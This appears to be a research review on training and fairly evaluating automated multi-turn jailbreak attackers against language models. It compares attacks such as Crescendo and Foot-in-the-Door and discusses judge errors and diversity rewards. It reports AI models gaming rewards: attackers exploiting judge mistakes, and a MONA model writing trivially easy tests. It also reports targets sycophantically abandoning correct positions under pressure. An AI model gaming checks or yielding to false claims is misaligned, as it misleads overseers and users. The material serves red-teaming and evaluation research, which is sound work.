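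Five turns is also a short horizon. The opening message can affect at most four later replies, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested their method in longer conversations. More turns should favour long-horizon training by giving an attacker more room to prepare. But they would also make every estimate of an early message's value noisier, so the advantage of long-horizon training could just as easily shrink.

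## Making budgets and judges equal

An attacker with more tries or a more lenient judge will look better regardless of how it was trained. These advantages can easily outweigh the 7-to-10-point gap between myopic and long-horizon training on Llama-3.1-8B and similar targets.

### What training and testing cost

An attacker uses compute once in training and again for every test goal. The basic unit for measuring both is the target call. Each target call usually comes with a call to the attacker, which writes the message, and a call to the judge, which scores the reply.

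Park and colleagues ran ten five-turn conversations per goal and went through the training goals twice, for 100 target calls per goal. They drew the goals from AdvBench, and training on all 520 of its goals would take 52,000 target calls and as many judge scores. The run took 10 hours 47 minutes with dynamic weighting and about two and a half minutes longer with α = 1. Generating conversations took most of that time, and updating the attacker took 29%. Computing the advantages took only a few thousandths of a second, so training with a myopic formula takes as long as training with a long-horizon one if the program generates and scores the same conversations.

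An outcome reward may need only one judge call per conversation instead of five. How much time this saves depends on the judge. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 took a median of 3.6 seconds to check an attack message, while a small classifier called Laya took 0.027 seconds to score a reply. The two tasks differ, but at those speeds 52,000 calls in sequence would take 52 hours with Opus and 24 minutes with Laya.

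Training pays off only if the attacker gets enough use. Suppose a planner considers four messages at each of five turns and plays each one on to the end of the conversation. That takes 4 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60 target calls per goal, compared with 5 for a trained attacker. If both succeed equally often, the training calls pay for themselves after

$$\frac{52{,}000}{60 - 5} \approx 945 \text{ goals}$$

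A developer with 200 goals and one target would do better to plan than to train an attacker, but training would be better for testing every new model on the same goals, provided the attacker doesn't need retraining each time.

A budget that counts calls to the target doesn't account for their length. The target processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so if all messages and replies are equally long, it processes one text at the first turn, three at the second and $T^2$ in total over $T$ turns. A five-turn conversation therefore requires processing 25 texts, compared with five for five separate one-message attempts. Storing the processed history avoids most of this extra work.

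### Separate conversations, branches and reruns

The methods for assigning credit and searching also need different numbers of calls. The table assumes that no conversation stops early:

| Method | Target calls per goal |
|---|---|
| Ten separate five-turn conversations | 50 |
| The same, with turn removal on three successes | 62 |
| Two-way tree over five turns, 32 endings | 62 |
| Four-way tree over five turns, capped at 32 branches | 116 to 340 |

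Turn removal reruns the last reply once for each earlier turn, so a successful five-turn conversation takes nine calls instead of five. In TRACE the average increase was much smaller, because the program skips this step for failed conversations and very short successful ones.

The two-way tree produces 32 endings with about as many calls as 12 separate conversations. But those endings share only two opening messages, so they are weaker evidence about which opening is best than 32 separate conversations would be. The number of calls the four-way tree takes depends on when the program removes surplus branches. If it removes them before the target answers, the tree takes 4 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 116 calls. If it removes them afterwards, the tree takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 calls, more than twice as many as 32 separate conversations.

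### One longer conversation or several fresh starts

A setup turn is useful only if it raises the chance of success more than a second separate attempt would. If the shop's chatbot grants 30% of direct requests for a discount, at least one of two separate requests succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$, so a two-turn conversation that opens with the preparatory question must succeed more than 51% of the time to do better. The threshold is the same for larger budgets. Five such conversations beat ten direct requests only if each conversation succeeds more than 51% of the time.

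The threshold is higher if the tester stops at the first success and uses the remaining calls elsewhere. Direct requests then take $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ calls per success. Two-turn conversations that succeed with probability $S$ take $2/S$ calls per success, so $S$ must exceed 60% for them to need fewer calls.

The threshold is lower when some goals are harder than others. If direct requests succeed 60% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the average is still 30%, but at least one of two attempts succeeds on only $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^2) = 42\%$ of goals. A setup turn may also lead to success on goals where direct requests never work, however many times they are retried.

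How much repetition helps also depends on the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at different temperatures in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. Park and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0, where repeating a message should bring the same reply. Fresh starts can then help only if the attacker rewords its message, so the natural baseline is the same attacker limited to one message per attempt and sampled several times.

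*AutoAdv* (2025) shows why multi-turn attacks should be compared with the same number of independent single-turn attempts. Its attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% with five, and the paper attributes the increase to gradual steering and learning from the target's replies. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real fresh starts would probably do worse because some goals are harder than others, so the conversation may still have helped, but we can't tell from these two success rates alone.

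In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how often simply repeating a harmful request succeeds without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B unchanged. None succeeded when they collected one answer per request. When they collected 100, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check found about 42%.

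Giving two attacks the same budget also reversed their ranking. Against Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while one that uses fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% with only one reply. When each could collect at most five replies per goal, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

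### Five attacks under one limit

In *MT-JailBench* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn attacks using the same budgets and judges. Crescendo escalates gradually from a harmless opening, and Foot-in-the-Door also moves towards the goal in small steps. Chain of Attack follows a prepared series of messages and backtracks when it stalls. ActorBreaker approaches the goal through related people or things and can switch between them. X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy.

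The attacks first ran with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target per goal, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The limit on exchanges matters because the final conversation doesn't show retries. With three retries at each turn, a five-exchange transcript could have taken 20 exchanges to produce.

Zhang and colleagues also rescored the attacks with three judges and counted a success only if all three agreed. These are the attack success rates against GPT-5, in percent, on 159 HarmBench goals:

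| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Common limit, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Common limit, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo came last under the original conditions and second under the common ones. On the other three targets (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3), it came first with both controls applied. The limit on exchanges hurt X-Teaming, ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack most, because they rely on restarting, switching or backtracking. Crescendo's slight rise amounts to about one goal and could easily be due to chance.

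Foot-in-the-Door gained little from its larger budget, but its success rate depended heavily on its own judge. When Zhang and colleagues scored its conversations with Chain of Attack's judge, which also gives yes-or-no verdicts, the rate fell by more than half. They suspect that judges designed for one attack can fit it too closely.

The three-judge rule isn't neutral either. The strictest of the three judges uses a five-point scale that Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming already use to guide their own attacks. Foot-in-the-Door uses a more lenient judge, so it may stop at a reply that scores too low on the scale, even with calls left. A fairer comparison would use one judge to stop all the attacks and another to count the successes.

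All five attacks use existing models and follow written procedures, without training the attacker. *MT-JailBench* therefore provides evidence about how to compare attackers, but not about which reward horizon trains a better one.

### What judges get wrong

Judges can agree with each other and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had classed as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which counts successes in many of the experiments described earlier, was right about only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests. For some test goals, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

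The test understates judges' accuracy on ordinary conversations because it uses replies that one judge had already accepted, which excludes most of the obvious refusals. Its attacks were also not multi-turn conversations of the kind described here. But an attack success rate is calculated from the number of accepted replies, so errors among those replies directly affect the result.

These errors also add up with the budget. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, and the errors are independent, an attacker that never truly succeeds will still appear to succeed on

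$$1 - 0.99^{k}$$

of its goals after $k$ replies. That is 1% for a single reply, about 5% for one five-turn conversation and 14% for three. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in an attack that can sample up to 10,000 replies per goal. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it came out weakest after a correction for wrongly accepted replies.

The choice of judge can also affect whether an attack looks gradual. Park and colleagues recorded the turn at which each successful conversation first succeeded. For their version of SEMA, the average was 3.06 under the HarmBench classifier and 1.56 under Qwen3Guard, the judge they used in training. Part of this gap may arise because the two judges count different conversations as successful. Still, a lenient judge can make an attacker seem to need little preparation.

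### How attackers learn a judge's mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes in testing distorts the result. If the same judge also supplies the training rewards, the attacker can learn to cause those mistakes.

*Reward Integrity*, by a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes two ways this can happen when testing a financial chatbot's safeguards. In one task, the attacker has to include a given piece of personal information in a text without a detector noticing it. An attacker that leaves the information out also gets past the detector, so the program must check that the information is there. The second is giving an attack credit for the wrong failure. If the goal is to get a discount and the shop's chatbot gives out the manager's phone number instead, the chatbot has failed, but the attack hasn't achieved its goal.

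The team found 274 cases in which Opus 4.8 seemed to have credited the wrong failure, and a manual review confirmed all of them. Another judge, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 (81%). It rejected only about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited, so general strictness doesn't fully explain the higher rate. Training Laya on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, but a judge trained this way may also learn Opus's errors. The team selected the 274 cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common false successes are. The team also didn't test how such errors affect an attacker's training.

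Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied that effect on mathematics problems instead of red teaming. They trained a small model with GRPO against judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. A flaw can affect training only if the model produces the worthless answer and the judge accepts it, so the expected number of false rewards per update is

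$$N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $p$ is the share that show the pattern and $f$ is the chance that the judge accepts it. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest $p \times f$, and in only six was it the one the judge accepted most readily.

Suppose 2% of the shop chatbot's replies refuse a discount but use the word "discount" several times, and the judge accepts 60% of these. Out of 1,000 replies, that gives 12 false successes. If 0.5% of replies offer a real discount, that makes five, so the attacker is rewarded more often for false successes than for real ones. A more unusual reply that the judge always accepts, but that occurs only once in 1,000 replies, matters much less at first.

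Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A false success there is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Resistant targets create the same conditions for a red-teaming attacker. However, Lyu and colleagues had taught the model the worthless answers before training, and control runs without this step showed no exploitation within 300 updates. The result is therefore better evidence of which flaw gets exploited first than of how often exploitation happens.

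### Whether longer horizons make exploitation worse

A wrong outcome score affects every message in the conversation, rather than just one as in myopic training. But in a five-turn conversation, judging every reply gives the judge five chances to make a mistake, while an outcome reward based on the last reply gives it one. So which objective is more affected by random errors depends on both the horizon and the number of replies the judge scores.

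Long-horizon training can also reward exploits that take several turns. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The problem disappeared when the researchers rewarded each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful it would be later.

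In red teaming, the attacker usually can't change the judge, but it can change the meaning of the text the judge reads. Suppose it persuades the shop's chatbot to call free gift wrapping "your discount" and then asks for a discount. The chatbot agrees, and a judge that reads only the last reply counts this as a success. The first message gets no reward by itself, so myopic training gives the attacker no incentive to set up this trick, but long-horizon training can reinforce it. A judge that reads the whole conversation could catch it.

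Myopic training doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a judge in a single turn, and it prevents the gift-wrapping trick only by removing the incentive for all setup turns, including genuine ones. Farquhar and colleagues restore some foresight through the overseer's estimate, which must not depend on what happened later. Bullwinkel and colleagues' reward for how well an attacker's messages progress is similar, because it also doesn't depend on what the target does afterward. An attacker could still learn to write messages that only look promising.

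There is little direct evidence from red teaming. Against gpt-oss-20b, Park and colleagues' attacker with dynamic weighting succeeded on 66 of 543 goals according to the HarmBench classifier and 126 according to Qwen3Guard. The attacker may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, or Qwen3Guard may be more lenient. Scoring the attacker's conversations with both judges before and after training would help distinguish these explanations, since exploitation should widen the gap. Park and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the myopic attacker, so it is unknown whether the gap grows with the horizon.

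The choice of judge probably doesn't explain why myopic training did better against gpt-oss-20b. The myopic attacker succeeded on 153 goals according to the HarmBench classifier, more than the dynamic-weighting attacker did even according to the more lenient judge.

### What a fair comparison must report

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They liken many published comparisons to judging one drug by three-year survival and another by two-year survival. A fair comparison of attackers trained with different horizons should report:

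- the test goals, and whether success means a failure at any turn or in the last reply
- the target's version, temperature and reasoning effort
- all target calls in training and testing, including retries, discarded branches and reruns, with attacker and judge calls listed separately
- success rates at several budgets, alongside the same attacker limited to one message and given the same number of target calls
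- which judge supplied the rewards, which one stopped the conversations and which one counted the successes
- human checks of both successes and failures from each attacker
- results from several training runs per objective

The human checks need fairly large samples. If about 80% of each attacker's counted successes are genuine, checking 100 per attacker gives a standard error of 5.7 points on the difference between them. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 500 checks per attacker.

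## Whether training finds gradual and varied failures

An attack success rate measures only how often an attacker succeeds, even when budgets and judges are equal. An attacker can score 95% by repeating one trick that works on the first message. A developer looking for gradual manipulation failures, or for many different weaknesses, needs other measurements.

### How soon the attackers succeed

Park and colleagues recorded the turn at which each successful conversation first produced a failure. They did this for their attacker with dynamic weighting and for their version of SEMA, on five targets:

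| Judge | SEMA | Dynamic weighting |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| WildGuard | 2.38 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.56 | 1.43 |

The attacker trained to look ahead therefore succeeds quickly. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its training target, successful attacks took an average of 1.43 turns under the HarmBench classifier. Any success after the first turn takes at least two turns, so at least 57% of the successes must have come in reply to the opening message. Against Qwen2.5-7B, where the average was 1.26, at least 74% did. These first-turn successes cannot be gradual failures, because there was no earlier conversation.

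The exception is gpt-oss-20b, where SEMA was quicker under all three judges. The averages also cover only successful conversations, and the two attackers succeeded on different goals.

### Why looking ahead can produce a quick attacker

The return that Park and colleagues maximize adds up the scores of all five turns. If a success at turn $t$ lasts until the end of the conversation, and each failing reply scores 1, the conversation earns

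$$R = 5 - t + 1 = 6 - t$$

A success from the first turn has a return of 5, and one from the third turn has a return of 3. Suppose a direct approach to the shop's chatbot gets a discount from the first turn 60% of the time, and a patient approach gets one from the third turn 90% of the time. The direct approach has an expected return of $0.6 \times 5 = 3.0$ and the patient one $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so training favours the direct approach even though it fails four times as often.

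If only the last reply counts, the expected reward is 0.6 for the direct approach and 0.9 for the patient one, so training favours the patient approach. The ranking under the summed return also changes if the chatbot withdraws its discount after one turn, because the direct approach then has an expected return of only 0.6.

However, a reward given only at the end favours neither quick nor slow approaches if they work equally often, and an untrained attacker will usually find a quick one first.

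The difference in reward may explain part of the gap between SEMA and dynamic weighting, but the two attackers also started from different models, and SEMA writes all its messages in advance. Park and colleagues used last-turn credit to train another attacker from the same base model as the dynamic-weighting attacker. Its first-success turn would be a much better comparison, but they report that measure only for SEMA and the dynamic-weighting attacker.

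The dynamic-weighting attacker was quick, but when only the last reply counted, it did about as well as SEMA against its training target, Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on 71.4% of goals and SEMA on 71.1%. On the other four targets, it succeeded on 57.2% and SEMA on 43.9%.

### Asking the final request cold

A late first success isn't proof of a gradual failure either. The attacker may have wasted two turns and then sent a message that would have worked at once. A more direct test is to send the same final message $m$ with and without the conversation $h$ that led up to it:

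$$\Delta = P(\text{failure} \mid h, m) - P(\text{failure} \mid m)$$

Suppose the attacker discusses price matching with the shop's chatbot and then asks for £5 off a kettle that a competitor sells for less. With the earlier turns in place, the chatbot agrees in 14 of 20 fresh replies. In a new conversation it agrees in 3 of 20, so $\Delta = 0.55$, and most of the agreement is due to the earlier turns. If it had agreed in 13 of 20 in a new conversation, $\Delta$ would be only 0.05. The attack success rate counts each case as one success.

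Several details affect the result:

- The tester has to sample new replies on both sides. Reusing the original success would exaggerate $\Delta$, because the conversation was selected for having succeeded.
- The final message must make sense by itself, and both conditions should use the same wording. This is the main difference from the removal of turns described earlier, which leaves the message as it was.
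- A third condition with the same number of irrelevant turns, for example about opening hours, separates the effect of preparation from that of length.
- Twenty replies per condition give a standard error of up to 16 points for one conversation, so the estimate is more useful as an average over many.

The tester should also ask for the original goal directly, several times, to check whether the conversation was needed. Ranking attackers by the number of goals that pass both tests can give a different order from ranking them by success rate. If one attacker succeeds on 180 of 200 goals and 15% of those successes are gradual, it has found 27 gradual failures. Another that succeeds on only 120, half of them gradually, has found 60.

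### False beliefs under long pressure

Some of the clearest slow failures don't involve forbidden content. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to a correct position while a user disagrees for up to 25 turns. The user is a language model that follows written instructions and was not trained as an attacker. It reads each reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge. Half of the 200 opening questions rest on a false claim, such as that traffic lights work by weight sensors in the road, and the other half rest on a stereotype.

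A judge scores every reply from 4 (holds the correct position firmly) to 0 (asserts the false belief as generally true), and the conversation ends at 0. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each target had reached 0:

| Target | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
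| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

A five-turn test would have found no failures on stereotypes in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and the judge, which may have affected its own results. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

On two to eight of the false-fact questions, these models did not state the correct position in their first reply, and the table counts those questions as failures. Excluding those questions, GPT-5.6 Terra still abandoned the correct position on 63 of 98.

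A longer conversation gives the user more chances to overturn an answer, so the rising rates don't prove that pressure accumulates. One check is to compare later challenges with earlier ones. Gemini at first answered 94 false-fact questions correctly, and the next four challenges overturned 45 of those answers. If every challenge were equally effective, five more would overturn about 56% of the remaining answers, but they overturned 42 of 49, or 86%. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 53%, close to the actual 52%. Accumulated pressure therefore looks likely for Gemini, while extra chances could explain DeepSeek's second five turns. This isn't conclusive, because the answers that are easiest to overturn go first, which makes later challenges look weaker than they are.

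Adapting to the replies seems to matter. Against DeepSeek on false facts, fixed scripts succeeded on 20% of questions within five turns, and the adaptive user succeeded on 50%. When the adaptive user had only four kinds of argument to choose from instead of 24, it succeeded on 33%. The scripts also differed from the adaptive messages in wording, so the 30-point gap isn't all due to reading the replies.

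Tang and colleagues also found that a falling position score did not reliably predict a later collapse. If such a score were used as a process reward, the attacker would earn credit for many small concessions that don't lead to a collapse. The score dropped after 44.3% of turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of turns that used plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose when to use each, and may have favoured emotional appeals when the target was already wavering.

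*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that the target kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last in 31.5% of 300 five-turn conversations. Direct questioning shifted the target towards the user's side in 51.0% of conversations, and debate did so in 36.3%. Debate still produced more agreement overall, because targets conceded from the first turn, which left them little room to drift. A measure of drift would therefore make debate look weaker even though it was more effective, so drift needs to be reported with the first-turn failure rate.

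### Drift without an attacker

Targets can also drift from their instructions when nobody is aiming at a particular failure. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a harmless example in which Llama-3.1-8B had to keep to a word limit while later messages pushed it toward a different style. It exceeded the limit on the second and third turns, then returned to it on the fourth when a reminder restated the rules. This is a single conversation, but it suggests another way to test gradualness, by checking whether restating the original instructions undoes the failure.

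*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites studies of similar changes in a model's personality. One found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama-2-70B talked to itself. Another traced the drift in a model's internal activity and found it particularly in conversations with vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

These studies show that slow failures exist beyond the five turns that most trained attackers use, but none of them trains an attacker with either reward horizon, so they don't show which objective would find those failures. Long tests also take a lot of computation. By the earlier calculation, a 25-turn conversation involves processing 625 texts, compared with 25 for a five-turn conversation. Tang and colleagues limited each set to 100 questions for this reason.

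### What developers test

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models, cover conversations as well as single requests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that multi-turn behaviour was in line with Opus 4.8. On a new set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. The turn at which a target first raises a concern is a natural counterpart to the attacker's first-success turn, and it could reveal an improvement even if the final failure rate stayed the same.

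OpenAI has concentrated on distress. Its tests for the *GPT-5.6* system card include mental-health conversations in which a simulated user behaves adversarially, and it used such tests again for the *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Both companies have released newer models since.

The need for such tests was already visible in 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August version of GPT-5 scores of 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, where higher is better. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that, between the two versions, the company worked with clinicians to teach the model to recognize distress and calm a conversation down. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

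These scores help to compare versions of a model, but showing how many of the failures were gradual also requires a score for the same requests made with no earlier conversation.

### Why training settles on a few approaches

Suppose approach $j$ succeeds with probability $q_j$ and the attacker uses it with probability $\pi_j$. The expected success rate is $\sum_j \pi_j q_j$, which is highest when the attacker always uses the best approach. If nine approaches work 60% of the time and a tenth works 62%, a perfectly trained attacker uses only the tenth, and the developer learns nothing about the other nine.

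Many training methods penalize the attacker for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. With such a penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi_j \propto \pi_{\text{ref},j}\, e^{q_j/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref},j}$ is how often the frozen copy uses the approach and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An approach that succeeds 10 points more often than another gains a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$ over it. That is 1.1 for $\beta = 1$ but 7.4 for $\beta = 0.05$, so a weak penalty leaves most of the narrowing in place.

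*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much attack variety fell in three runs that alternated between training an attacker and training a defender. It defined variety as the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same goal, divided by that average before training. After 24 updates, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while the typical success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%. In two runs, variety first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value, so an early check can be misleading.

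In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that training against a learning defender delayed the attacker's loss of variety but did not prevent it. After 12 updates, the attacker facing a learning defender kept 89% of its variety, while the one facing a frozen defender kept 50%. After 24 updates, they kept 55% and 52%. By the end, more than 80% of the attacks in both runs began with the same four words.

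In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set, so rewarding only success pushes the attacker towards a narrower group from the start. However, Tava did not change the reward, the follow-up has only one run per condition, and all the attacks were single messages.

If an attacker settles on a quick approach during training, gradual failures can become harder to find, because the attacker stops producing the conversations from which it could learn a slow approach.

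### Rewarding different attempts

Beutel and colleagues changed the reward. In their "multi-step" training, the attacker sees its earlier attempts at a goal but the target does not, so no attempt can prepare the target for a later one.

The diversity reward for attempt $T$ is

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi(p_t), \phi(p_T)\big)$$

where $\phi(p)$ represents the style of attack $p$ and sim measures similarity. To get the style, the program takes a numerical representation of the attack's meaning and removes the part that describes the goal. It multiplies the diversity reward by the success reward, so an attempt that is original but useless earns almost nothing.

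These are the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo:

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained on success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with varied goals | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, with rewards for new styles | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but it produced nearly ten times as much variety. Success here means that a general safety classifier flagged the reply. On a stricter test, which checked whether the reply met the specific goal, the multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. Much of their variety was therefore in failures the tester hadn't asked for.

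Park and colleagues offer an optional bonus that compares the messages sent at the same turn of different conversations:

$$d_i = \log\frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L^{(-i)} + I)}$$

$L$ is a table of similarities between the messages, $L^{(-i)}$ is the same table without message $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant grows as the messages become less alike. For a group of ten messages, with similarities scaled so that identical messages score 1, the bonus is $\log 1.1 \approx 0.10$ if all the messages are identical and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if they are completely unrelated.

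The bonus increased variety but lowered the success of the attacker with $\alpha = 1$ by about one point on Llama-3.1-8B and two points on three similar targets. An attacker built on the older Qwen2.5-3B lost about one point in each case, but gained four points against Gemma-2-9B.

This bonus could discourage setup turns, though. The program adds it only to turns whose score passes a threshold, so an original preparatory question that gets a harmless reply may receive no bonus. And because the return sums the rewards from every turn, a conversation that succeeds on the first turn can receive the bonus five times. Giving it once per successful conversation would remove that advantage.

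### Variety in whole conversations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, pay for variety once per conversation. Their attacker writes all its messages in advance and earns its main reward from the target's last reply, like SEMA. Conversations that are effective enough also earn a bonus for using approaches that are rare in their group. The main part of it is

$$-\sum_k p_{i,k} \log \bar{p}_k$$

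where $p_{i,k}$ is the share of approach $k$ in conversation $i$ and $\bar{p}_k$ is its average share in the group. If 80% of the group's messages to the shop's chatbot mention a competitor and 20% mention loyalty, a conversation that relies only on loyalty earns 1.61, and one that relies only on the competitor earns 0.22. Further bonuses reward wording that differs from other attacks once the topic has been removed.

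Removing the topic also matters for measuring variety, because ordinary similarity scores mostly reflect what an attack is about. By one measure, attacks on the same goal with different approaches had an average similarity of 0.65, while attacks on different goals with the same approach had 0.35. With the topic removed, SEMA was the least varied of the multi-turn attackers on AdvBench, at 0.17, and TROJail was the most varied of the earlier attackers, at 0.34. Both learn mainly from the last reply, so an outcome reward doesn't determine how varied an attacker will be.

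The new attacker scored 0.36. At equal numbers of successful attacks, it used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct approaches as SEMA against three commercial targets. The numbers were kept equal because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new approach. With ten conversations per AdvBench goal, the new attacker succeeded on 71.0% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA, although neither had trained against that model. Against GPT-5-mini, SEMA succeeded more often on AdvBench (26.9% to 20.0%) but less often on HarmBench (23.3% to 35.2%).

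Requiring attacks to be effective before they earn the bonus keeps it useful. In a small test with 30 goals, dropping this requirement raised variety from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut success with one conversation from 66.7% to 41.3%. Diversity rewards can also destabilize training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but made training collapse under another combination of settings.

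Song and colleagues label the approach at every turn, but they don't test whether the early turns were necessary. A conversation can use five approaches in five turns and succeed only because of the last message. To reward variety among gradual failures, a developer could give the bonus only when the final request fails if sent without the earlier turns. This would take at least one extra call to the target per successful conversation, and more if the target's replies vary between attempts.
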